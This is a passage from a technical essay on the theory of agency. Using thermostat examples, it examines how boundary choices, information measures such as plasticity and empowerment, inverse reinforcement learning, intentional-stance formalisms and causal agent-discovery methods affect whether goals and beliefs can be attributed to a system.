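3. Find the function in the class that predicts these targets with the smallest mean squared error, and call it f₂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new function, for k rounds in all.
5. In each state, take the action to which the final function gives the highest value.

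The algorithm uses a state only to calculate the value of a function at that state. For a given record from the Atari game, that value is the same whether the shrinking is counted as part of the agent or the environment, so the algorithm behaves identically wherever the boundary between them is drawn.

The usual proof that it works does not have this property. The proof assumes that for every function in the class, the class also contains the function giving the exact average target in each state. Whether this assumption holds depends on what counts as a single state. In the small example, the prediction of 0.5 is exactly right if there is one state and wrong everywhere if there are two.

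Jiang replaces this with a weaker assumption. For every function f, the class must contain a function g that matches the targets on average over any mix of states the learner could reach by following policies built from its own functions. The prediction of 0.5 meets this condition in both descriptions of the small example.

However, matching on average isn't enough. Suppose the reward is always 0.5 in both A and B, and the learner can choose between two functions. One predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, so it is right on average but has a mean squared error of 0.25. The other predicts 0.6 in both, which is wrong on average, but its error is only 0.01, so the algorithm would choose it. Jiang therefore adds a condition on the squared error that lets the algorithm identify g, and another that requires the records to cover the states the learner might meet.

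From these assumptions, he shows that each round of updating brings any two functions closer together by a factor of γ or less, on the permitted mixes of states. Repeated updating therefore leads to a function f* in the class that further updating leaves unchanged on those mixes. The final guarantee is

reward of the learned policy ≥ reward of the policy based on f* − (2/(1 − γ)) × (√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᵏ V)

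where V is the largest total reward possible and ε now limits the fitting error in each round. More data reduces ε and more rounds reduce γᵏ, so the learned policy eventually does as well as the one based on f*. The boundary affects none of these quantities. In the small example, the guarantee is now 0.5 under both descriptions.

The learner is now compared with a policy based on one of its own functions, because a comparison with the best policy imaginable would depend on the boundary. Jiang also has to restrict which functions and mixes of states may appear in the assumptions. With a function that equals 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, an average over many states would reveal the expected reward in that state, and the boundary would matter again. He calls his general condition for boundary-invariance "not perfectly rigorous", and he does not recommend abandoning boundary-dependent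 proofs, which are easier to write.

This is a clear case of an exclusion that makes an invariant possible, and it is better justified than most because the learner cannot compute the excluded functions, which is a fact about the program. To apply the same idea to a bacterium, we would first have to decide which functions the bacterium can compute, and people could disagree about that as easily as about its boundary.

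Data alone would not always resolve such a disagreement. Jiang proves that no algorithm can reliably determine from a limited sample whether the usual assumption holds. If there are so many possible states that none appears twice in the records, a reward that depends on a coin toss looks exactly like one that is fixed in each state but varies irregularly between states. An experimenter who could return to the same state would soon see the difference, but would first have to choose a boundary, because "the same state" might mean the same screen or the same contents of the computer's memory.

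### Measuring influence in bits

Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the influence of observations on actions, and empowerment as the influence of actions on observations. Like Jiang's approach, these measures require only the actions and observations once the interface is fixed. They need no reward function or comparison with an optimal policy.

Both start from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

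H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two quantities influences the other. Suppose a fair coin decides each thermostat reading, "cold" or "warm", and the heater has no effect on the coin. The thermostat's switch turns the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm". The mutual information between the reading and the switch is then 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin. It would also be 1 bit if the switch controlled the reading.

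Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, adds a direction by taking events in order. With i for the step, it is

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Abel and colleagues generalise this to let the two sequences cover different periods. One can then measure, for example, how much Monday's readings influence Tuesday's switching. The observer still takes the largest value over a set of environments to get plasticity, and over a set of policies to get empowerment.

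For the thermostat with coin-toss readings, earlier actions don't help predict the next toss, so the next action has an entropy of 1 bit without the reading and zero with it. The plasticity is therefore 1 bit per step. The heater doesn't affect the readings, so the empowerment is zero, and it would be zero for any other policy in that room.

### The mirror and the trade-off

An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment because swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns a policy into an environment. Abel and colleagues call this equality a mirror. The coin-toss room therefore has an empowerment of 1 bit per step over the thermostat.

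Their other main result is a limit on the sum of the two quantities. Massey and a coauthor had proved a conservation law, by which the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the total mutual information between the sequences. Abel and colleagues extend this law to sequences from different periods. Since the total cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence, a given agent in a given environment satisfies

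plasticity + empowerment ≤ the smaller of n log₂|𝒪| and m log₂|𝒜|

where |𝒪| and |𝒜| are the numbers of possible observations and actions, and n and m are the numbers of steps in the two periods. The published theorem uses b − a for the length of a period that runs from a to b inclusive. That would make the limit zero for a single step, although the thermostat has 1 bit of plasticity in one step, so the length should be b − a + 1. With two readings and two switch positions, the limit is then 1 bit per step. The thermostat in the coin-toss room uses all of it for plasticity.

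Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time. The limit applies only when learning and control are measured over the same period, so the mouse could still learn a lot at one time and control a lot at another.

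### A reliable thermostat has no empowerment

In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity. For example, suppose a room is always warm one step after the heater has been on and always cold one step after it has been off. A thermostat responds to every reading by turning the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. But anyone who knows the earlier actions can predict each reading, so the reading adds no information about the next action.

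The mirror result implies that the same holds with the roles reversed. A deterministic thermostat is a deterministic environment from the room's side, so the thermostat's own empowerment is zero, which agrees with the earlier direct calculation. The argument applies to any deterministic policy, however sophisticated, such as a chess program that always makes the same move in the same position.

If the criterion for agency is that both quantities are above zero, and empowerment refers only to the system's own policy, no deterministic system is an agent in any environment. A fault can even turn a thermostat into one. Take the room from earlier sections, where a warm room turns cold with probability 1/4 when the heater is off, and suppose that a loose contact makes the heater fail to start one time in ten after a "cold" reading. Whether it starts is now uncertain, and it determines the next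 reading:

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits of empowerment at each cold step

The faulty thermostat also has some plasticity, so it meets the criterion, and the reliable one does not.

One can avoid this result by allowing other policies. The table gives the long-run values for the reliable thermostat in bits per step. The last column gives the values when every possible policy is allowed, including randomized ones.

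| Room | Plasticity | Empowerment, own policy | Empowerment, any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss sets the reading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The heater alone sets the reading | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A warm room cools with probability 1/4 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.41 |

With any policy allowed, the thermostat is an agent in the third room only. But the last column now describes how much the room would respond to anything with the same interface, rather than the thermostat itself, so it would be the same for a thermostat stuck at "on". In the third room, the policy with the most empowerment leaves the heater off about three times in four when the room is cold. The two figures for that room add up to slightly more than 1 bit, which doesn't violate the limit because they belong to different policies.

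Allowing other policies helps only if at least one of them involves chance. If the set contains only "always on" and "always off", each policy has zero empowerment, so the maximum is zero, even though one produces a warm room and the other a cold one. A single policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them would have 1 bit of empowerment in the second room. Plasticity depends in the same way on whether an observer treats two deterministic rooms as a set of two environments or as one environment that begins with a coin toss. Anyone comparing two measurements would need to know which description each observer used.

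Abel and colleagues acknowledge that zero plasticity in deterministic environments may look odd. They suggest measuring how much observations influence a system's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. A deterministic environment can look random to an agent that has forgotten what happened earlier. Measuring influence on memory or beliefs may well be better, but observers would have to agree on what the agent remembers, which is hard to establish from the outside.

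### Choices that the measure leaves open

Even with the interface and the environment fixed, two observers can get different numbers by choosing different periods. In the coin-toss room, today's readings have 1 bit of influence per step on today's switching and none on tomorrow's, because the thermostat uses only the latest reading. If a device learned the household's habits, today's readings could have some influence on tomorrow's switching. The choice of period therefore partly determines whether the measure picks up only reaction or something closer to learning.

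Abel and colleagues also mention measuring how much observations influence which policy a system is following. If the available policies are "always on" and "always off", the thermostat in the coin-toss room switches between them at random and scores 1 bit per step. If its own rule is also available, the thermostat can be described as following that rule all the time, and it scores zero. Adaptation therefore again depends on a reference class, in this case the set of available policies.

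The modeller also has to decide which variables are actions. In one test in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, an external schedule controls part of what happens. Treating the schedule as the system's choice gives an empowerment of 1 bit, while treating it as part of the background gives zero. The paper describes the first model as wrong, which seems right, but the calculation works equally well in both.

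The proposed criterion also leaves open whether plasticity and empowerment must occur together. The thermostat is plastic in the coin-toss room, and some policy has empowerment in the room that the heater controls, but neither room has both. LuValle and colleagues construct a similar case for their own measure of two-way influence. In half of the situations, influence runs only from agent to environment, and in the other half only from environment to agent. The averages suggest strong influence in both directions, although no single situation has both.

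The criterion also leaves out goals. LuValle and colleagues prove that success at a simple regulation task requires a minimum amount of information to pass through the controller, as long as the disturbances are unpredictable, call for different responses and have no other route to the output. They then construct controllers with identical information measurements and opposite results. The thermostat can be used to show the same thing. Suppose the coin toss decides whether the weather is cold or mild, and the tenant is comfortable only when the heater runs in cold weather and stays off in mild weather. The thermostat always keeps the tenant comfortable. If an electrician wires it backwards, the tenant is never comfortable, but the thermostat's plasticity is still 1 bit per step.

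## Whether behaviour alone can settle a system's goals and beliefs

A thermostat has the same plasticity whether the electrician wired it correctly or backwards, so an observer must attribute a goal to it to tell the two apart. The obvious approach is to infer the goal from the thermostat's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning poses this problem formally, starting with a policy and looking for a reward that the policy maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000.

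A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy then earns zero and is therefore optimal. It fits a working thermostat, one stuck at "on" and one wired backwards equally well, so it is useless for telling their goals apart. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) use this fact in a proof in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and they call the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour ill-posed because many rewards typically fit the same behaviour.

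Many rewards other than zero fit the same behaviour. In the room from earlier sections, where a warm reading adds 1 to the reward and a step of heating subtracts c, the ordinary switching rule is best for every c between 1/4 and 4. However long someone watched the thermostat in that room, they could not tell whether a step of heating matters a quarter as much as a warm reading or four times as much.

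### Goals and beliefs together

That observer knew how the room worked and assumed that the thermostat "knew" it too. Behaviour is a weaker guide to a system's goals when its beliefs are also unknown. Someone who carries an umbrella on a sunny day may expect rain, or may just like the umbrella.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) attribute goals and beliefs together. They ask when it is consistent to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a thermostat truly is one.

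McGregor and colleagues describe the system's outward behaviour with a transducer, which gives the probabilities of the next output and a rule for which transducer replaces it after that output and the next input. The thermostat needs only two, one that outputs "on" and one that outputs "off". Either one is replaced by the "on" transducer after a "cold" reading and by the "off" transducer after a "warm" reading. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the system would do after readings it never gets, so any ambiguity they find can't come from a shortage of data.

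The attributed goals and beliefs take the form of a teleo-environment. This is a second transducer, which receives the system's actions and returns readings. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system cannot see. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once. If S(π, ε) is the probability that policy π achieves this in teleo-environment ε, the attribution is permissible when

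S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every policy π′

The teleo-environment need not resemble the room the thermostat is actually in. It represents the world as the system supposedly takes it to be.

### Two theorems about attribution

McGregor and colleagues prove two main results about which systems one can describe in this way:

- Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial.
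- A system is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

A teleo-environment in which success never happens is enough for the first result, because every policy then has a success probability of zero, just as every policy earns zero under a reward function that is always zero.

Half of the second result rests on the contrived environment described earlier, in which a system that departs once from its rule loses all further chance of success. The other half concerns systems that behave randomly. One example is the earlier thermostat with a loose contact, whose heater fails to start after one cold reading in ten. At the next cold reading, this thermostat is a mixture of two others, one whose heater certainly starts this time and one whose heater certainly doesn't:

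S(faulty) = 0.9 × S(starts) + 0.1 × S(doesn't start)

An average cannot be higher than both of the numbers it averages. In any teleo-environment, then, at least one of the two alternatives does at least as well as the faulty thermostat, so the faulty thermostat is never the only optimal system.

Whether a thermostat is deterministic can depend on the interface. If vibrations in the wall determine when its contact fails, the thermostat will appear deterministic to an observer who counts the vibrations as inputs and random to one who records only the temperature.

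A deterministic system does not have a unique goal. In the theorem, goals and beliefs determine behaviour, so anyone who knows the right teleo-environment can work out exactly what the system will do. But many teleo-environments are consistent with the same behaviour.

The contrived environment has infinitely many versions, since any probability of success strictly between 0 and 1 at each step would specify the same policy. Environments that differ more can also specify it. For example, one could credit the thermostat with believing that correct switching brings success only until the first success, and that backwards switching brings it afterwards. Correct switching is still the only optimal policy, since only the first success counts.

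Classical decision theory leaves less freedom. In its best-known theorems, a person's preferences fix a utility function up to a change of zero point and unit, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But those theorems start from preferences, and a theorist who sees only behaviour does not have these. McGregor and colleagues point out that one policy can have very different teleo-environments, with no simple conversion between them.

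They also prove that, when at least two actions are possible, a teleo-environment must meet two conditions to specify a policy. As long as the system behaves optimally, every reading must remain possible, and the system must never be certain that it has succeeded. Otherwise, there would be some situation in which it could do anything and still be optimal. The familiar room fails the first condition because it is never cold just after the heater has been on. An observer who attributes true beliefs about this room to the thermostat therefore cannot derive what it would do if the room were cold then.

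### Updating on a success that nobody saw

An attribution should also stay consistent over time. If a system has a belief and then receives a new reading, its later behaviour should fit an updated version of that belief. McGregor and colleagues show that this is always possible, though the update differs slightly from the usual one.

Their example is easy to adapt to a thermostat stuck at "off". Suppose the observer attributes to it the belief that success comes with probability 3/4 at each step while the heater stays off, but that after the first success, any further success depends on the heater staying on. Leaving the heater off is the only optimal policy, since it is sure to bring a first success eventually.

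One step later, the thermostat has output "off" and received a reading. It cannot see whether it has succeeded, and Bayes' rule applied to the action and reading gives a probability of 3/4 that it has. The chances of at least one success from now on are

Off: 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 13/16

On: 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1 = 15/16

The thermostat correctly leaves the heater off, even though these beliefs seem to imply that it should turn it on. Its actions matter only if success has not already happened, so it should act as if success has not happened.

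McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding update value-laden filtering. The observer updates the attributed belief on the action, the reading and the assumption that no success has occurred, even if one has. They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible sequence of actions and readings, the rest of the policy is optimal for the updated teleo-environment.

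The ordinary form of Bayes' rule also works if the observer first edits the teleo-environment so that success can happen only once. This edit doesn't change any policy's probability of success. One observer can therefore say that the system updates its beliefs in the ordinary way, and another that it systematically ignores the chance of having already succeeded, and the system's behaviour could not distinguish between the two descriptions.

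Value-laden filtering can fail when a system has limited memory. In a version of a classic puzzle, a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one but cannot remember passing the first. All the driver can choose is a probability p of continuing at each exit:

Probability of success = p(1 − p)

The best choice is p = 1/2, which succeeds one time in four. So among drivers without memory, a random policy can be the only optimal one. But once the driver has passed an exit, the updated problem is to leave at the next one, and the coin-tossing policy is no longer optimal. It succeeds half the time, while a driver without memory who continues at only one exit in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time.

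Randomness does not cause the failure, because the update also fails in McGregor and colleagues' second example, where the best policy available to a system with too few memory states is deterministic. They prove that the update works for any class of policies that allows splicing. Splicing means following one policy in the class until a particular history occurs and then switching to another, which a driver with no memory cannot do.

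### Watching a system in many environments

One response to this ambiguity is to restrict which goals are allowed. Amin and colleagues assume that every state has a reward between −1 and 1, which excludes very little because larger rewards can be scaled down to fit. They also consider rewards that depend on only a few features of each state, which leaves fewer unknowns. The family of heating costs above is an extreme case, with only one unknown. But that family excluded the zero reward only because the value of a warm reading was set at 1 in advance, and nothing in the behaviour justified that choice.

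Amin and colleagues' main proposal is to observe the same system in many tasks. They consider a person whose standing concerns, such as safety and courtesy, carry over across tasks. A self-driving car might earn its task reward by parking neatly but box in the neighbours, which its owner would not have done. In each task, the person maximises the sum of a fixed reward θ, unknown to the observer, and a task reward R, which the observer knows.

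If the observer can choose the tasks, the procedure is a guessing game like "higher or lower":

1. Pick one state as a reference and set its unknown reward to 0.
2. Build an environment in which the person starts in any other state and can either stay there or move to the reference state for good.
3. Add a known reward R to each of the other states and none to the reference state.
4. If the person stays in a state, its θ is at least −R. If the person leaves, θ is at most −R.
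5. Change R to split the remaining range in half, and repeat.

Since θ starts somewhere between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01 for all states at once. A constant added to every state remains unknown, but it makes no difference to behaviour in any task of this kind. Within its assumptions, this completely solves the problem of the zero reward. A person whose θ really was zero would maximise R alone.

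An observer who cannot choose the tasks is at a disadvantage, because the same task may keep coming up and reveal nothing new about θ. Amin and colleagues instead bound the number of times a learner can act badly enough to need correcting. With d unknown rewards and a tolerance of ε, the bound grows like d² log(d/ε), and they show that in the worst case no method can do better than d log(1/ε).

The method requires a system that responds to the added rewards. Nobody can bribe a thermostat to leave the heater off. But an observer can move it to other rooms. If q is the probability that a warm room turns cold when the heater is off, which is 1/4 in the familiar room, a similar calculation gives the best policy for each cost:

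- Always on, if c is less than q
- The ordinary switching rule, if c is between q and 1/q
- Always off, if c is more than 1/q

The table compares an ordinary thermostat with a smarter controller that uses a heating cost of 1/2 to work out the best policy for each room. The ranges are what an observer could infer about c by assuming the device behaves optimally.

| Value of q | Smart controller | Inferred c | Ordinary thermostat | Inferred c |
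|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Switches | 0.25 to 4 | Switches | 0.25 to 4 |
| 0.4 | Switches | 0.4 to 2.5 | Switches | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| 0.6 | Always on | At most 0.6 | Switches | 0.6 to 1.67 |
| 0.9 | Always on | At most 0.9 | Switches | 0.9 to 1.11 |

Four rooms are enough to place the smart controller's cost between 0.4 and 0.6. For the ordinary thermostat, the same four rooms give a range that narrows to exactly 1 as q approaches 1. Both the wall-unit frame, which sets the cost at 1/2, and the heating-system frame, which sets it at 0, therefore appear to be wrong.

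This conclusion depends entirely on what the thermostat is assumed to believe. Amin and colleagues assume that the system knows each environment, but the thermostat cannot tell how draughty a room is. If we instead assume it believes every room is like the familiar one, any cost between 1/4 and 4, including 1/2, fits its behaviour everywhere.

The same choice arises when behaviour seems to refute a goal. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, so that a cold reading starts the cooling and the room stays cold. No positive cost makes this the best way to get a warm room, so we can say either that the thermostat doesn't want warmth or that it mistakes the air conditioner for a heater. Observing a system in many environments can settle its goals if its beliefs are known, but most of that gain is lost if we allow a wide enough range of possible beliefs.

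### Reading beliefs off internal states

If behaviour leaves the beliefs open, an observer might look for them inside the system. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define what it would take for a machine's internal states to represent beliefs. The observer needs a model of how some hidden fact h produces the machine's inputs, and a map that assigns to each internal state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y). The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires whenever the state changes. When the hidden fact is fixed and input s takes the machine from state y to state y′, this means

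ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) × P(s | h) / P(s | y)

where P(s | y) is the probability that the belief in state y gives to the input.

One of their examples is a machine that stores the difference between the number of times it has received each of two inputs. Imagine a counter that goes up by 1 for every cold reading and down by 1 for every warm one. An observer could interpret it as working out whether it is in a draughty house, where 2/3 of readings are cold, or a snug one, where 1/3 are. Starting from even odds, a count of k corresponds to

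odds of a draughty house = (2/3 ÷ 1/3)ᵏ = 2ᵏ

Each cold reading doubles the odds, as it should. But the same machine can be interpreted as if 3/4 of readings are cold in a draughty house and 1/4 in one that isn't. Each cold reading then triples the odds, so a count of k means odds of 3ᵏ. At a count of 2, the machine believes the house is draughty with 80% probability under the first interpretation and 90% under the second. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the internal dynamics alone cannot determine which interpretation is correct.

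Still, internal states do rule out some beliefs. An ordinary thermostat stores only its last reading, so its state after "cold" is the same whether that was the first cold reading or the hundredth. If beliefs must be represented in internal states, the thermostat cannot have a gradually growing belief that the house is draughty. An observer who looked only at its behaviour could attribute this belief to it, by supposing that the same switching rule is best whether or not the house is draughty and so never needs to change.

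The definition is too lenient in one respect. When an input has probability zero under the current belief, Bayes' rule is undefined, and Virgo and colleagues then allow any new belief. We can therefore interpret the thermostat as certain, after each cold reading, that all future readings will be cold. When a warm one arrives, it becomes certain that all future readings will be warm. Few people would call this reasoning, but it satisfies the definition. Virgo and colleagues suggest that extra conditions could deal with such cases.

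In another respect, the definition is too strict. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn. But in the finite case, a machine can have a non-trivial one only if some changes of state are impossible, not just unlikely. Otherwise a given input could lead to any state, so every state would have to carry the same belief. If a counter with a limited range has even a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any other count, only the trivial interpretation is left. Real devices are noisy, so a usable standard would have to accept approximate updating, which Virgo and colleagues leave to future work.

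Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden and the system gets only indirect evidence of it. A machine counts as solving a given POMDP if its states can be consistently read as beliefs about the hidden state, and if in every state its output is the best action for that belief:

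output(y) = π*(ψ(y))

where π* is the optimal policy for the POMDP. Biehl and Virgo propose to call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. They differ here from Orseau and colleagues, who compare how well different descriptions predict, because an interpretation only has to be consistent with the machine's physical workings.

Their worked example resembles a thermostat. The machine stores a number m between 0 and 1, and it outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. They interpret m as the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. Suppose that m is 0. The machine outputs 1, and according to the POMDP the world then moves to state 1 with probability 1/2. Input 1 has probability 1/5 if the world is now in state 1 and 3/5 if it is in state 2, so when that input arrives, Bayes' rule gives

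(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4

The machine's own formula for updating m also gives 1/4. Checking the other cases is tedious, as Biehl and Virgo admit, but anyone who knows the machine's dynamics can do it. All observers should therefore agree on whether a particular machine solves a particular POMDP.

Observers may disagree about which POMDP to try. One with zero reward and nothing to learn also fits every machine here, because every action is then equally good. Even a sensible interpretation of the thermostat has an alternative that fits its behaviour equally well. On the usual reading, its sensor is accurate, its switch runs a heater, and it wants the room warm. It would act the same way if it believed that the sensor reported the opposite of the truth and the switch ran a cooler, and it wanted the room cold. The two decision problems are identical except that "warm" and "cold"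 are swapped.

People would reject the second reading because real thermostats are connected to heaters and have accurate sensors. But these are facts about the thermostat's surroundings, which both papers leave out so that a system can have consistent but false beliefs. Virgo and colleagues mention two other kinds of evidence that might be used to choose between interpretations, namely what a device's designer intended and what evolution selected for. Neither is a fact about the system's present behaviour or internal dynamics.

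### What a behavioural standard would need

Some combination of goals and beliefs makes any system's behaviour optimal, so the existence of such a combination cannot be the universal standard for agency. Observers using that standard would never disagree, but they would count everything as an agent, including a lectern. Requiring the behaviour to be the only optimal one would exclude only systems that behave randomly. A thermostat stuck at "on" would then count as an agent, while one that switched randomly because of a loose contact would not.

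For some purposes the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and colleagues point out that if a task keeps repeating, a learner can copy the behaviour it has seen without knowing the reward. The ambiguity matters when someone uses the attribution to predict what a system will do in a new environment. In the familiar room, heating costs of 1/2 and 1 predict the same behaviour. In a room that cools with probability 0.6, a controller that knows the room would leave the heater on if the cost were 1/2 and keep switching it on and off if the cost were 1.

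Observers could narrow down a system's goals by agreeing to attribute only beliefs that match its actual surroundings, at least where it has had a chance to learn about them. They could then test the goals they attribute across environments, and some systems would fail the tests. But observers would need a separate justification for this rule, because the behaviour is equally compatible with false beliefs. They would also misdescribe systems that are mistaken, such as a bird that attacks its own reflection.

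McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not determine which permissible attributions are better or more natural, so it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that bounded rationality, the study of decisions made with limited memory or computing power, may provide the answer. Limiting the policy alone would not be enough, because the contrived environment still singles out any deterministic policy that the limits allow. The limits would probably have to apply to the attributed beliefs as well. A belief that one must act in exactly this way or lose everything has to specify the entire policy, so an observer could reject it as needlessly complicated. However, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that a preference for simplicity is not enough to recover the goals of a system that may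 be irrational.

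## Whether causal models can settle the source of action

A thermostat's behaviour in one room fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. An experimenter can learn more by changing what the thermostat's actions do, then checking whether its switching rule changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects.

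A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock example to argue against Orseau and colleagues' method, which relies only on a system's actual behaviour and so may classify an accidental fit as goal-directed.

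If the definition works, it also identifies the source of an action as whatever has the rule that adapts. Abel and colleagues, however, use the same work to argue that the source depends on the reference frame.

### Interventions and mechanism variables

A causal graph has an arrow from A to B if changing A would change B while everything else in the graph stayed fixed. Such a change is called an intervention, and it differs from an observation. Someone who sees a thermostat turn the heater on can infer that the room is cold, whereas turning the heater on by hand makes the room warm. P(warm | on) is the probability that the room is warm after seeing the heater on, and P(warm | do(on)) is the probability after turning it on.

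Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism of the switch is the thermostat's rule, and the mechanism of the temperature is the way the room responds to the switch. Flipping the switch by hand once does not change the rule. A change to a mechanism lasts through every trial, so a system that can learn has time to respond.

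Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't influence each other. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between mechanisms and use them to find agents. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses between left and right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse's chances of getting it are

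Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

If the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. The causal model therefore has an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule.

### Running the algorithm on a thermostat

Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats but don't run their algorithm on one. A simple case has three variables: the switch, the temperature that follows and the tenant's comfort. The room starts cold, turning the switch on warms it, and the tenant likes warmth. The procedure is:

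1. List the three variables and their three mechanisms.
2. For each ordered pair of these six, hold the other four fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does for any setting of the other four, draw an arrow.
3. Test each arrow between mechanisms, say from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. The arrow is "terminal" if the response survives when W no longer affects anything else, but disappears when V no longer affects anything.
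4. Wherever there is a terminal arrow, label V a decision and W a utility.

Step 3 separates what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues only as a means. The results for the thermostat depend on whether its designers are still at work. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, but designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat.

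| Change | Finished thermostat | Thermostat with its designers |
|---|---|---|
| The heater now runs when the switch is off | Same rule | Opposite rule |
| The tenant now prefers the cold | Same rule | Opposite rule |
| The heater runs when the switch is off, but the tenant doesn't mind the temperature | Same rule | Same rule |
| The tenant prefers the cold, but the switch is disconnected | Same rule | Same rule |

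The finished thermostat's rule never responds to changes in the heater or the tenant's taste, so the algorithm finds no agent. When the designers are included, the rule responds to both. The arrow from the temperature's mechanism is not terminal, because the designers would ignore the heater if the tenant didn't mind the temperature. The arrow from comfort's mechanism is terminal, because comfort has no effects in the graph and the designers would ignore the tenant's taste if the switch did nothing. The algorithm therefore labels the switch a decision and comfort a utility.

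Both columns describe the same device with the same three variables. They differ in whether the experimenter makes the change before or after the design is finished, so the timing of the change is another choice that defines the reference frame. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that the designers matter, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Similarly, for most reinforcement learning programs, they treat the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy, because it no longer changes.

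Including the creation process makes many things count as agents. A manufacturer who cuts a rubber plug to fit a pipe would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe, so the plug and its manufacturer together count as an agent, although the plug itself does no more than the rock.

### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct graph, including which variables are decisions and utilities and which of them belong to the same agent. The proof needs five assumptions:

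- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents respond optimally to every change in a mechanism, so they must know about the change.
- An agent that has several equally good rules always picks the same one.
- Terminal arrows lead only to decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its inputs in any deterministic way.

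The first assumption fails when a person and a robot share a utility, and the algorithm then merges them into a single agent. The second makes the result depend on how well the experimenter informs the system. A thermostat that takes two weeks to learn how a room responds would fail a one-day test but might pass a month-long one. Kenton and colleagues address this by measuring a rule only after learning has settled, which works for systems whose learning reaches that point.

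The assumption about terminal arrows nearly presupposes the conclusion, because it rules out anything that passes the test without being a decision. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm finds agents that fit the definition, but it cannot show that the definition is right.

The last assumption is hard for an experimenter to satisfy. An electrician can rewire a heater, but nobody can freely choose how a tenant's comfort depends on temperature. Roman Leventov argued in a comment on *Discovering Agents* that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it or observe it separately from its variable. That seems too strong, because scientists often have good evidence about mechanisms they can't manipulate, such as those inside stars. But many verdicts about agency would still rest on thought experiments, because nobody could carry out the interventions they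 require.

### Which variables the graph includes

The algorithm's results depend on the list of variables it starts from. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is then correct or incorrect.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
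| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These results are consistent. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the way builders turn blueprints into thermometers, which doesn't change with the temperature scale. Without the blueprint, the mechanism covers the whole process that produces thermometers, including the designer, so it does change with the scale. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a choice of variables is in a sense a frame, and that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent". Three years later, Abel and colleagues argued the same about agency in general.

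All three modellers find an agent, but a different choice of variables can hide it. Suppose someone studies the thermostat with its designers and records only one reading and the switch setting that follows. To count as terminal, an arrow into the switch's rule must disappear when the switch no longer affects anything. The switch has no effects in this model, so removing its effects changes nothing and no arrow can meet this condition. The algorithm therefore finds no agent, whereas it finds one if the modeller also records temperature and comfort.

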